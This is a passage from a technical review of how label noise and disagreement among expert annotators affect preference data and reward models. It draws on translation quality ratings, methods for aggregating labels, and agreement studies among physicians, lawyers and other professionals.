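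Gao and colleagues put the noise in typical preference data at 20% to 40%. Much of their evidence consists of disagreement rates, such as 19% to 37% for human labels on the chatbot test MT-Bench. The share of wrong labels can be lower than the disagreement rate. At 37% disagreement, each side is wrong 24.5% of the time if both are equally reliable and equally likely to err on every pair. If they differ only in their standards, there may be no errors.

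### Effects of added noise on trained models

Experiments that deliberately reverse labels avoid this uncertainty, because the researchers know how much noise they added. Shen and colleagues did this with four preference datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels reversed, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the arithmetic above suggests. Keeping 79% can still leave a model barely better than guessing, which scores 50%. A model whose best accuracy was 65%, for example, would fall to 51%.

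Wu repeated the test on HH-RLHF with two reward models. Reversing 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected answers halved when Wu reversed about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect noise, because it doesn't measure the size of the gap.

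*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were random. A random label is right about half the time, so this is roughly equivalent to reversing a quarter of the labels. With entirely random labels, accuracy was 53.2%.

Noise in the preferences also affects language models trained on them. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives win rates, the share of comparisons in which the trained model's answer was preferred.

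| Labels reversed | DPO, HH-RLHF | Noise-resistant variant, HH-RLHF | DPO, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 85.8% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 84.4% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 82.1% | 55.5% |

The first row has no added noise, but the original labels already contain disagreement. If a quarter of them were wrong, reversing 30% of all the labels at random would bring the share of wrong labels to 40%.

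Gao and colleagues controlled the total label noise by using a large reward model as the source of correct labels. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped at 45%. This is roughly as expected if the signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2e, where e is the noise rate, since raising e from 40% to 45% halves the signal.

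Gao found little difference between spreading label errors evenly over all pairs and concentrating them on close ones. Wu found a large difference depending on which pairs had the errors. Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps changed the smaller reward model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after reversing the 30% with the largest gaps. The two results are compatible because the correct answer remained the more likely label in Gao's experiment, even on close pairs, while Wu reversed every label in the chosen group and so trained the model consistently toward the wrong answer. A 60 to 40 split among experts on a close pair resembles Gao's case, while an error that the experts share resembles Wu's.

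Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the training labels were reversed, the model's picks scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet its own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

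Removing suspect labels can help, but it may also remove real differences of opinion. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One flagged a label as suspect when it conflicted with the majority vote of six reward models. On HelpSteer2, removing the flagged pairs raised the average score of the trained model's answers from 6.51 to 6.83, while reversing their labels lowered it to 5.46. If most of those labels had been plain mistakes, reversing them should have helped. The scores came from another reward model, which may share the biases of those six.

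Filtering for agreement can also change which qualities a model learns to reward. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on sets of 2,000 summary comparisons with different levels of agreement. A set with the full range of agreement gave the highest test accuracy, but rewards from the set with only the most agreed-upon pairs correlated better with experts' ratings of factual consistency (0.75 against 0.35). The full-range set did better on coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and relevance (0.74 against 0.51).

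## Combining the labels of several experts

When several experts label the same item, a developer has to combine their labels into something a model can train on, such as one score, one preferred answer or a percentage. Organisers of translation evaluations have an easier task because they only need to rank a dozen or so systems. Their results show when averaging overcomes disagreement and why it helps a reward model less.

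### Ranking systems from disputed ratings

Experts who disagree about individual texts can still agree about which systems are best. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected three professional MQM ratings for every translation by 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems. They compared the raters' system rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

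| Average tau between two raters | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems on a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Ranking systems on all documents both had rated | 0.69 | 0.85 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.29 means two raters order about 65% of system pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.85 means 93%. The English-Chinese raters agreed less than the English-German raters on single documents but more overall. One likely reason is that they shared about 90 documents, while two English-German raters shared only about 25 or 50.

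Disagreements about different segments cancel quickly as scores are averaged over more segments. Suppose system A is better than system B by 0.5 MQM points on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 5 across segments. A would be ahead on a single segment only 54% of the time, but it would be ahead on an average over 100 segments 84% of the time, and over 900 segments 99.9% of the time.

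In the first version of their paper, Freitag and colleagues estimated how many ratings a reliable ranking needs. They simulated smaller evaluations by resampling their data, with one rating per segment, and compared each resulting ranking with the one from the full data. They needed 951 ratings per system to reach an expected tau of 0.9 for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English. With ten systems, a tau of 0.9 means about two of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of the noise, so the fourfold difference suggests that Chinese-English ratings were about twice as noisy relative to the gaps between systems. The full data came from the same raters, so these figures show how easily a smaller study could reproduce their ranking, not whether the ranking is correct.

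A reward model gains less from averaging because it has to score individual answers, most of which nobody has rated. It can learn about the wrong verb in the burrata sentence only from training items with similar faults. If a fault is common, such as a missing "not", many experts will have judged it and their differences average out, but if it is rare, the model learns the opinions of only one or two experts.

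### Strict and lenient raters

Combining labels does not cancel every difference between experts, because some experts are consistently harsher than others. Freitag and colleagues gave each rater a similar amount of work, with the same number of segments from each system. The raters' average scores still ranged from 0.85 to 1.23 times the overall mean for English to German, and from 0.71 to 1.26 times for Chinese to English. Raters also differed in which errors they penalised.

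| Score relative to the mean | All errors | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German rater 2 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| English-German rater 3 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Chinese-English rater 3 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.94 |
| Chinese-English rater 4 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

English-German rater 2 looks close to average overall but was lenient about accuracy and harsh about everything else. Dividing all of this rater's scores by 0.90 would not correct that imbalance. This rater would probably prefer a fluent but loose translation to an accurate but stiff one more often than colleagues would.

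Differences in strictness can distort a ranking if different raters judge different systems. The best machine system for English to German had a mean score of 2.02, and the worst had 2.99. If the strictest rater had judged only the best system and the most lenient rater only the worst, the scores would have been about 2.48 and 2.54, almost a tie.

Riley and colleagues recommend that the same rater judge every system's translation of a given document. To test this, they simulated many small evaluations and counted how often a repeat confirmed all the significant differences between systems. For English to German, using the same rater roughly doubled that rate compared with unrestricted assignment.

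They also found that, with a fixed budget, rating each document once is better than rating half as many documents twice. A second rating reduces only the noise from raters, while a new document also reduces the noise from the choice of texts. They caution that other kinds of evaluation may need a different balance, and that a more repeatable ranking could still be further from the true one.

### When normalising scores does harm

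A common way to correct for differences in raters' strictness is to convert each score to a z-score by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly, because it helped most when raters had been assigned badly.

Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, explains how standardizing each annotator's scores can do harm. Suppose an annotator scores four translations 25, 50, 50 and 75, where higher is better. A 50 then becomes a z-score of 0. If the batch instead contains a very bad translation and the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes 0.39. If it contains an excellent one and the scores are 25, 50, 75 and 100, the 50 becomes −0.39. The annotator may have been equally strict each time, but standardization treats a difference between the texts as a difference between annotators.

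Knowles tested how much this mattered at WMT from 2018 to 2020 by removing the human translations and recalculating the z-scores. If the correction removed only differences in strictness, the order of the remaining systems should not have changed. It changed for 4 of 21 language pairs when annotators scored isolated sentences, and for 18 of 25 when they scored whole documents. A batch of whole documents was usually too small to include every system, so some systems more often shared a batch with strong competitors. Many of the changes were small, but in the 2020 English-German data, Knowles could make one system significantly worse or better than another by lowering the human translations' scores by different amounts.

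Most of these scores came from crowd workers and researchers, but the same problem would affect professionals who rate different material. Knowles suggests estimating annotators' strictness by having them all score a shared calibration set. But an annotator's strictness may not be fixed. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, which uses WMT data of this kind from 2022, found that small features of the interface can influence annotators' behaviour.

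Normalising an expert's scores changes how much that expert's preference counts in an average, but not which of two translations the expert prefers, because it shifts and stretches both scores in the same way.

### Averages and votes

The burrata sentence shows how much the rule for combining scores can matter. Here X is the original translation, Y is the alternative with two small slips, and a hypothetical third translator agrees with the second that the wrong verb is a minor error. Lower scores are better.

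| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean favours Y, while the median and two of the three experts favour X. If a share s of experts call the verb a major error, X's mean score is 1 + 4s, which is worse than Y's when s exceeds a quarter. In a vote, Y wins only when s exceeds a half. The choice of rule therefore determines what share of experts must call an error major before it outweighs two minor ones. The result also depends on the weights, since the mean would favour X if a major error counted for fewer than 4 points.

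Averaging makes sense if the split among experts reflects how readers would react. Misleading a third of readers may well be worse than making two small errors that every reader notices but doesn't mind. But averaging assumes that the weights measure harm correctly and that experts are as likely to err by being too harsh as too lenient. The median is safer if the 5 was a mistake, because one extreme score can't move it far.

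Correcting for strictness can also change the winner. Suppose Expert 1 is as strict as the strictest Chinese-English rater, at 1.26 times the mean, and the other two are as lenient as the most lenient rater, at 0.71 times the mean. Dividing each score by that expert's ratio gives X a mean of 2.26 and Y a mean of 2.41, so X wins with the lower mean.

A majority vote doesn't need weights, but it counts every expert equally. According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023), it works well when most annotators are accurate to a similar degree, and can do badly when their accuracy varies widely. If one expert is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and they err independently, the majority is right only 82% of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the best expert alone.

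### Estimating who is reliable

Developers seldom know which expert is best, but a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates this from the labels. It assumes that every item has one true label, and it describes each annotator by a table of probabilities, such as how often that person answers "minor" when the truth is "major". The method starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's table. It then uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

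This method can produce a different label from the majority's. Suppose the tables show that Expert 1 calls 90% of truly major errors major, and only 5% of truly minor ones. The other two are lenient, and each calls 30% of truly major errors major and 2% of truly minor ones. The probability that Expert 1 calls X major and the other two call it minor is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.44 if X is truly major, and 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.05 if it is truly minor. If major and minor errors are equally common, the probability that X is truly major is 90%.

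Without known answers, the method cannot check what is "truly major", so it estimates each expert's reliability from how well they agree with the others. If the two lenient experts share a standard, the method will tend to treat that standard as the truth and Expert 1 as exaggerating. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of methods for handling disagreement, explains that models of this kind attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators, not to ambiguity in the item. Braylan and colleagues report that a few items with known answers can help. A developer can easily write such items for wrong dates or nonsense words, but for disputed severities somebody would first have to settle the dispute.

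The method also needs a lot of data, because with K possible labels it estimates K(K − 1) probabilities per annotator. The labels none, minor and major require 6 probabilities, but the 15 error categories that Freitag and colleagues list for English to German require 210. Six of those categories each account for under 1% of errors. One remedy is to assume that annotators resemble each other, so that the estimates for an annotator who has labeled few items stay close to the group average.

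Another weakness of the Dawid-Skene method is that it ignores the order of the labels, though "minor" lies between "none" and "major". *AGORA* (2026) presents a method for combining ratings from language models that uses this order and so needs only K numbers per judge. The paper also proves that if the underlying quality is continuous, the Dawid-Skene method falls short of the best possible accuracy, however many items it has.

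### Adjudication

A developer can instead ask another expert to decide between the conflicting labels. This assumes that the adjudicator knows something the annotators did not, or can apply a rule they misread. Adjudication works well for missed errors, as when a native speaker settled that *Es* was wrong in the Spanish sentence about Eton. The later revision experiment by Riley and colleagues also suggests that a second look recovers many missed errors but keeps some false error marks.

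Adjudication helps less when experts differ in judgement. The native speaker's answer about *Es* did not settle its category. If an adjudicator declares the burrata verb a major error, the dataset becomes more consistent only because it now records the adjudicator's view of severity instead of the split among the experts.

### Keeping the split in the label

A soft label records the split itself. Two of the three experts prefer X, so the label gives X a preference of 0.67. If q is that share and d is X's reward minus Y's, training minimises

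loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d))

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), as before. The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals q, which here means a difference of 0.69. A majority vote would set q to 1. The loss would then keep falling as d grew, so on this pair alone training would never stop pushing the rewards apart. Using the three experts' choices as three separate training examples has the same effect as the soft label. Either way, three experts give only a rough estimate of the split.

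One person's label can also be soft. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose counting "slightly better" as 0.75 and telling annotators in the guidelines that it means 75% of people would prefer that answer. Their method assumes that labels match the population's preference on average. If so, they prove, finer-grained labels make a model less prone to fitting random noise than yes-or-no labels do. In their experiments, finer labels also gave more accurate reward models.

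The assumption fails when most annotators share a mistake. It also requires experts to predict other people's choices, which is different from reporting their own. For example, Expert 1 strongly prefers Y and might well call it much better, even though most of the panel prefers X.

When a dataset has only one label per pair, a developer can try to estimate how people would split between the two answers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to judge each pair ten times, then trained a reward model to leave a larger gap between the answers' rewards when those judgements were more one-sided. They tested it on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for questions with several good answers,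 but stayed at 0.80 for questions with one correct answer.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

Even with soft labels, ordinary Bradley-Terry training cannot tell two equally good answers from two that each have strong supporters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, separate the two cases with a model that predicts an average reward r and a standard deviation s for each answer. The probability of preferring A to B is then

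P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Preference pairs alone cannot determine both quantities, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one.

Two thresholds are enough to determine an answer's average and standard deviation. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1 and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 50% chance of passing the high one, its average must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

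On four preference datasets with split votes, this method produced better reward models than the alternatives, and better language models after training. The threshold labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the predicted spread does not reflect human disagreement alone.

MQM data could supply such labels directly, because each expert scores each translation separately. But a developer would first have to correct for differences in how strict the experts are. The formula treats an expert's opinions of translations A and B as independent, but a strict expert gives both lower scores. This effect cancels out when the same expert compares the two translations, but it increases the spread of the separate scores.

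### Modelling individual experts

Some models predict each annotator's labels. Xu and Jurgens describe two main designs. One gives every annotator a separate output layer on a shared network. The other represents each annotator by a learned list of numbers, which works better with thousands of annotators who each supply few labels. Both designs assume that people differ in stable ways, and the repeated Weibo and Japanese ratings partly support that assumption. But a model cannot learn a standard that a person does not apply consistently, and Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

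Expert translation data suit this approach because a few people each judge many segments. The six English-German raters in the data from Freitag and colleagues each judged about 7,000. For larger pools of annotators, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups those who tend to agree and models each group. On several subjective tasks, this worked better than a majority vote or a separate model for each person.

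A developer who uses such models still has to decide whose predicted judgement will guide training. In Jury Learning, a system that Xu and Jurgens describe, the user chooses the make-up of a panel and the model predicts how its members would vote.

### Merging spans and categories

Scores are relatively easy to combine because their average is also a score. Error categories such as "mistranslation" and "grammar" can't be averaged, and two experts rarely mark exactly the same stretch of text. Braylan and colleagues point out that voting and Dawid-Skene models depend on people giving identical labels, which becomes rare as the number of possible labels grows. Their method measures how far apart two labels are, so that near matches get partial credit.

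The simplest way to merge spans is to vote on each word. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2024) did this in *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question*, using spans that practising lawyers had highlighted in descriptions of people's legal problems as support for a given area of law. If one lawyer marks "I was fired from work" and another marks "fired from work", the merged span is "fired from work".

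The team then compared training on merged spans with training on each lawyer's spans separately. With an older language model, BERT, merging raised the F1 for exact spans from 11.8% to 18.2%. With DeBERTa, a better model, F1 was 18.2% without merging and 19.0% with it, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The benefit of merging may therefore shrink as models improve.

Voting on words can also delete an error that everyone noticed. If one translator marks a misplaced word and another marks its neighbour, no word gets more than half the votes, and the merged annotation contains no error.

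Voting separately on place, category and severity can produce a label that nobody gave:

| | Span | Category | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Whole phrase | Mistranslation | Minor |
| Expert 2 | Whole phrase | Terminology | Major |
| Expert 3 | One word | Mistranslation | Major |
| Majority | Whole phrase | Mistranslation | Major |

More complex models handle some of these problems. *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds* (2018) extends the Dawid-Skene model to spans by letting an annotator's reliability on one word depend on the labels of neighbouring words. The extended model can therefore account for an annotator who tends to start spans too late.

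Another option is to count how many experts changed each word. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, did this with six professional editors' corrections of the same translations. When they tested automatic error detectors against one editor's changes, the ranking of the best detectors could depend on which editor they chose. Using several editors largely removed this dependence. However, the counts do not show how serious an error is, or whether two neighbouring words contain one error or two.

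A developer who needs only scores can avoid merging spans by scoring each expert's marks and then averaging, as the Google scheme does. Merging the spans first can give a different score. Suppose three experts each mark one minor error in a passage, all in different places. Averaging their scores gives 1, merging the spans by majority vote gives 0, and keeping every span gives 3. The correct score is 3 if each expert found a real error that the others missed, and 0 if each marked a harmless phrase out of personal taste.

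### One label or several

A single label is easiest to justify when there is a right answer. Braylan and colleagues advise combining labels when annotators have little systematic bias, the instructions are clear and the task is more objective than subjective. In such cases, preserving the disagreement can do harm. For example, a soft label based on the professionals' marks on planted nonsense words would show the nonsense as acceptable to about a quarter of experts.

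One can argue for keeping every label because no way of combining them is neutral. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that averaged preferences describe a hypothetical user who resembles nobody in particular. The paper cites Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over directly to reward models. The example of X and Y supports the same point without the theorem.

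Gârbacea proposes training models on individual users' preferences, within shared safety limits. This works better for qualities like tone and length than for accuracy, because a reader who does not know the source language cannot tell when the translation gets a date wrong.

Storing individual labels is also useful in practice. A mean of 2.33 could come from scores of 5, 1 and 1, or from 2, 2 and 3. Someone who has only the mean cannot tell a dispute about a serious error from near agreement about small ones, and cannot later combine the scores using a different rule.

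Collecting several labels for every item is expensive, and the money might be better spent on labelling more items. A developer could have all the experts label a shared sample, much like the calibration set that Knowles suggests, and have one expert label each remaining item. The sample would show how strict each expert is and how often they disagree. If the developer recorded who labelled each item, they could take this into account when using the remaining labels.

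## Agreement in preference data outside translation

Developers also pay physicians, lawyers, scientists and programmers to judge the output of language models. The questions range from whether an answer meets a specific requirement to which of two reports is better, and agreement depends on the question as well as the profession.

### Physicians grading health answers

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well language models answer health questions. To check the benchmark's automatic grader, OpenAI asked physicians to judge, yes or no, whether an answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. They covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

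The physicians answered "yes" 77% of the time, so chance agreement would be 65% and kappa is roughly 0.36. *MeditronFO* (2026) scores the same judgements with macro F1, the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Physicians scored 0.672 against each other, and a language model scored 0.698 against the physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas also estimated where the variation in labels came from. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of it and the physician for only 2.4%, so differences in strictness mattered far less than among translators. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians' reactions to individual cases and to chance. This overstates the disagreement because their model has no term for the answer. The remainder therefore also includes real differences between good and bad answers. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, differences between physicians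 on the same case make up about 62% of the variation.

For some of the questions, physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty was present.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians could apparently agree on how well an answer handled an open medical question, but agreed less when the user had left out relevant facts. Developers could fill some of these gaps by collecting more complete questions, though the effect may be small, since the categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The criteria for vague questions may also be harder to apply. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that a successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases with criteria that physicians wrote for each one.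 Such criteria can settle points that a general criterion leaves open.

Strictness mattered much more in a study of psychiatrists, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists practised and compared ratings in a 90-minute session, then rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health prompts on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, was only 0.09 to 0.30.

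Agreement was lowest on how well a response set out the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2, because very few reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another, whose average was 3.8, was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Krippendorff's alpha on this scale was −0.20. A constant difference in strictness is enough to produce that value. Preference pairs would not show much of this dispute, because someone who gives nearly every response a 2 rates most pairs as equal.

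### Professionals comparing finished work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested OpenAI's and other companies' models on office work from 44 occupations. Professionals in each occupation saw a request, any reference files, and unlabelled work by a model and by a human expert. They spent over an hour on the average comparison, and three of them graded each piece of work by a model. A grader's score H is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders,

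agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement averaged 70.8%, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement and without correcting for chance. If graders never declared ties and preferred the human's work 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% of comparisons by chance, and 70.8% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.3. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work is easier to tell from a professional's, but chance agreement also rises when one side nearly always wins.

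Given the time graders took, haste is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Unclear requests could explain only part of it. Experts rated 8% of the tasks as underspecified, so even if graders had disagreed on all of those, they would account for only 8 of the 29 percentage points of disagreement. However, graders also considered structure, style and appearance, and a request can specify what to deliver but not how much these qualities count.

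In *MKA* (2026), three raters who knew the field applied separate pass-or-fail criteria to professional tasks. Their agreement was 99.8% by the GDPval formula, with a kappa of 0.996. The tasks differed from GDPval's, but the contrast suggests that much of the disagreement in GDPval comes from weighing one quality against another. Two accountants might agree that one report has the right total and the other a clearer layout, and still choose different reports. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) similarly reports that agreement on correctness improved by 11% when legal experts judged an answer point by point instead of on a five-point scale.

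HealthBench also used yes-or-no criteria, so the format alone does not guarantee agreement. The criteria must leave little to judge, and graders may write different ones. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders independently wrote marking criteria for business cases from the same solution materials. Their lists averaged 10.7 items, and two graders' lists typically differed in length by 3.6 items. Only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

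### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

MultiPref is closer to ordinary preference data. It contains 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The experts have a graduate degree in a relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025). *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that, when choosing between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. About a quarter of all labels are ties, so chance agreement is around 35% and kappa is roughly 0.2.

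Jha then took the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha concludes that the choice of annotators has a large effect on individual labels. But two groups from the same population could differ about as often if, on every pair, two thirds of all annotators preferred one answer, a sixth preferred the other, and a sixth called it a tie.

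| | Example with one population | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts disagree | 50% | 50.1% |
| Unanimous groups give different labels | 20% | 23.6% |
| Unanimous groups name opposite winners | 10% | 9.2% |

These figures therefore don't show that experts and crowdworkers apply different standards. Jha's tests of three language models as judges are better evidence that the two groups differ in some way. The models matched the crowd's majority label 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than they matched the experts'. The experts may have applied different standards, or they may have been less consistent.

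As with translation systems, averages were more stable than individual labels. Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref identically. But Jha estimates that with ten chatbots over the same range of quality, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing place.

### Why annotators prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), is the main study of why annotators disagree. They examined MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into four classes.

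| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Several reasonable readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Four kinds of dispute over refusing | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

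The shares add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server, and the other imitated its command prompt.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the answers. If one annotator missed an error in a long answer, a researcher reading it would notice the length more easily than the oversight. Three of the researchers labelled the causes of disagreement for the same pairs and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. The psychiatrists' reasons are more direct evidence because Jafari and colleagues interviewed them,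 but they interviewed only three psychiatrists.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models distinguish pairs on which annotators split from pairs on which they agreed. A model that does so should give the two answers in a split pair similar rewards. The test measured how often a strongly split pair had a smaller reward gap than an agreed pair, where guessing would give 50%. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. Two large public reward models scored 49% and 40% on MultiPref.

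Training on every annotator's label did not help, with results of 44% and 49%. The reward gap shrank even on pairs that annotators agreed on, and the models learned almost nothing about which new pairs people would disagree on. A model that predicted a spread of rewards for each answer did better, at 62% and 58%, without losing accuracy in predicting preferences. Such a model could flag pairs for more labels, but it would still miss many disputed pairs.

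Later work makes it less clear that the causes lie in the answers. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science graduate students label 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, with two students per pair. Each student scored the answers separately and, at another time, chose the better one. Two students made the same choice on 59% of pairs, and a student's choice matched their own scores on only 60%. The pairs that caused large disagreements in one format had only a 25% overlap with those that did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task format than on the pair. Chance may also explain much of the low overlap, because two labels are a poor measure of how contentious a pair is.

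Published agreement figures can also be high because conflicting labels were removed before agreement was calculated. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected three to five preferences per pair of answers on a six-point scale without ties. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, was 0.489. They then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs whose remaining labels still differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs with no clear overall preference raised it to 0.878. For example, if five annotators give −3, −2, 1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer, the method keeps 1, 1 and 2, which nearly agree, and discards both labels that favour the first answer.

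The larger *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes specialist labels for science, code and languages other than English, and reports weighted kappas above 0.8 in every part. If these were calculated after similar filtering, they are weak evidence of how often specialists agree.

### Comparing agreement across fields

Studies of law, science and programming add to the range of figures. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether models' reasoning about human rights cases contained the expected steps. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 comments from reviews of Nature-family papers were correct. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 comments on code into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise.

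The table marks estimates from published rates with "≈".

| Source | Judgement | Options | Raters per item | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's translators | Better translation | 2 | 6 | 62% | ≈0.24 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Health answer meets criterion | 2 | Usually 2 | ≈78% | ≈0.36 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Quality of mental health response | 5 | 3 | – | 0.09–0.30 (intraclass correlation) |
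| Patwardhan and colleagues | Better work product | 3 | 3 | 70.8%, with half credit | – |
| *MKA* | Work meets criterion | 2 | 3 | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| Jha, experts only | Better chatbot answer | 3 | 2 | 49.9% | ≈0.2 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Better chatbot answer | 3 | 2 | 59% | 0.40 (weighted) |
| Wang and colleagues, before filtering | Better chatbot answer | 6 | 3–5 | – | 0.49 (weighted) |
| *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* | Reasoning step is present | 2 | 3 | 97% | 0.14 |
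| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Review comment is correct | 2 | 2 | 85.8% | 0.28 or 0.82 |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | Type of code comment | 3 | 3 | 48–75% | – |

Ranking the fields by these figures would be a mistake. The legal study has the second-highest raw agreement but one of the lowest kappas, because nearly every expected step was present and so chance agreement was about 96.5%.

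The scientists' agreement has two corrected figures because their estimated chance agreement is about 80% under kappa and about 20% under Gwet's AC1. AC1 is a coefficient meant for data in which one label is much more common than the other.

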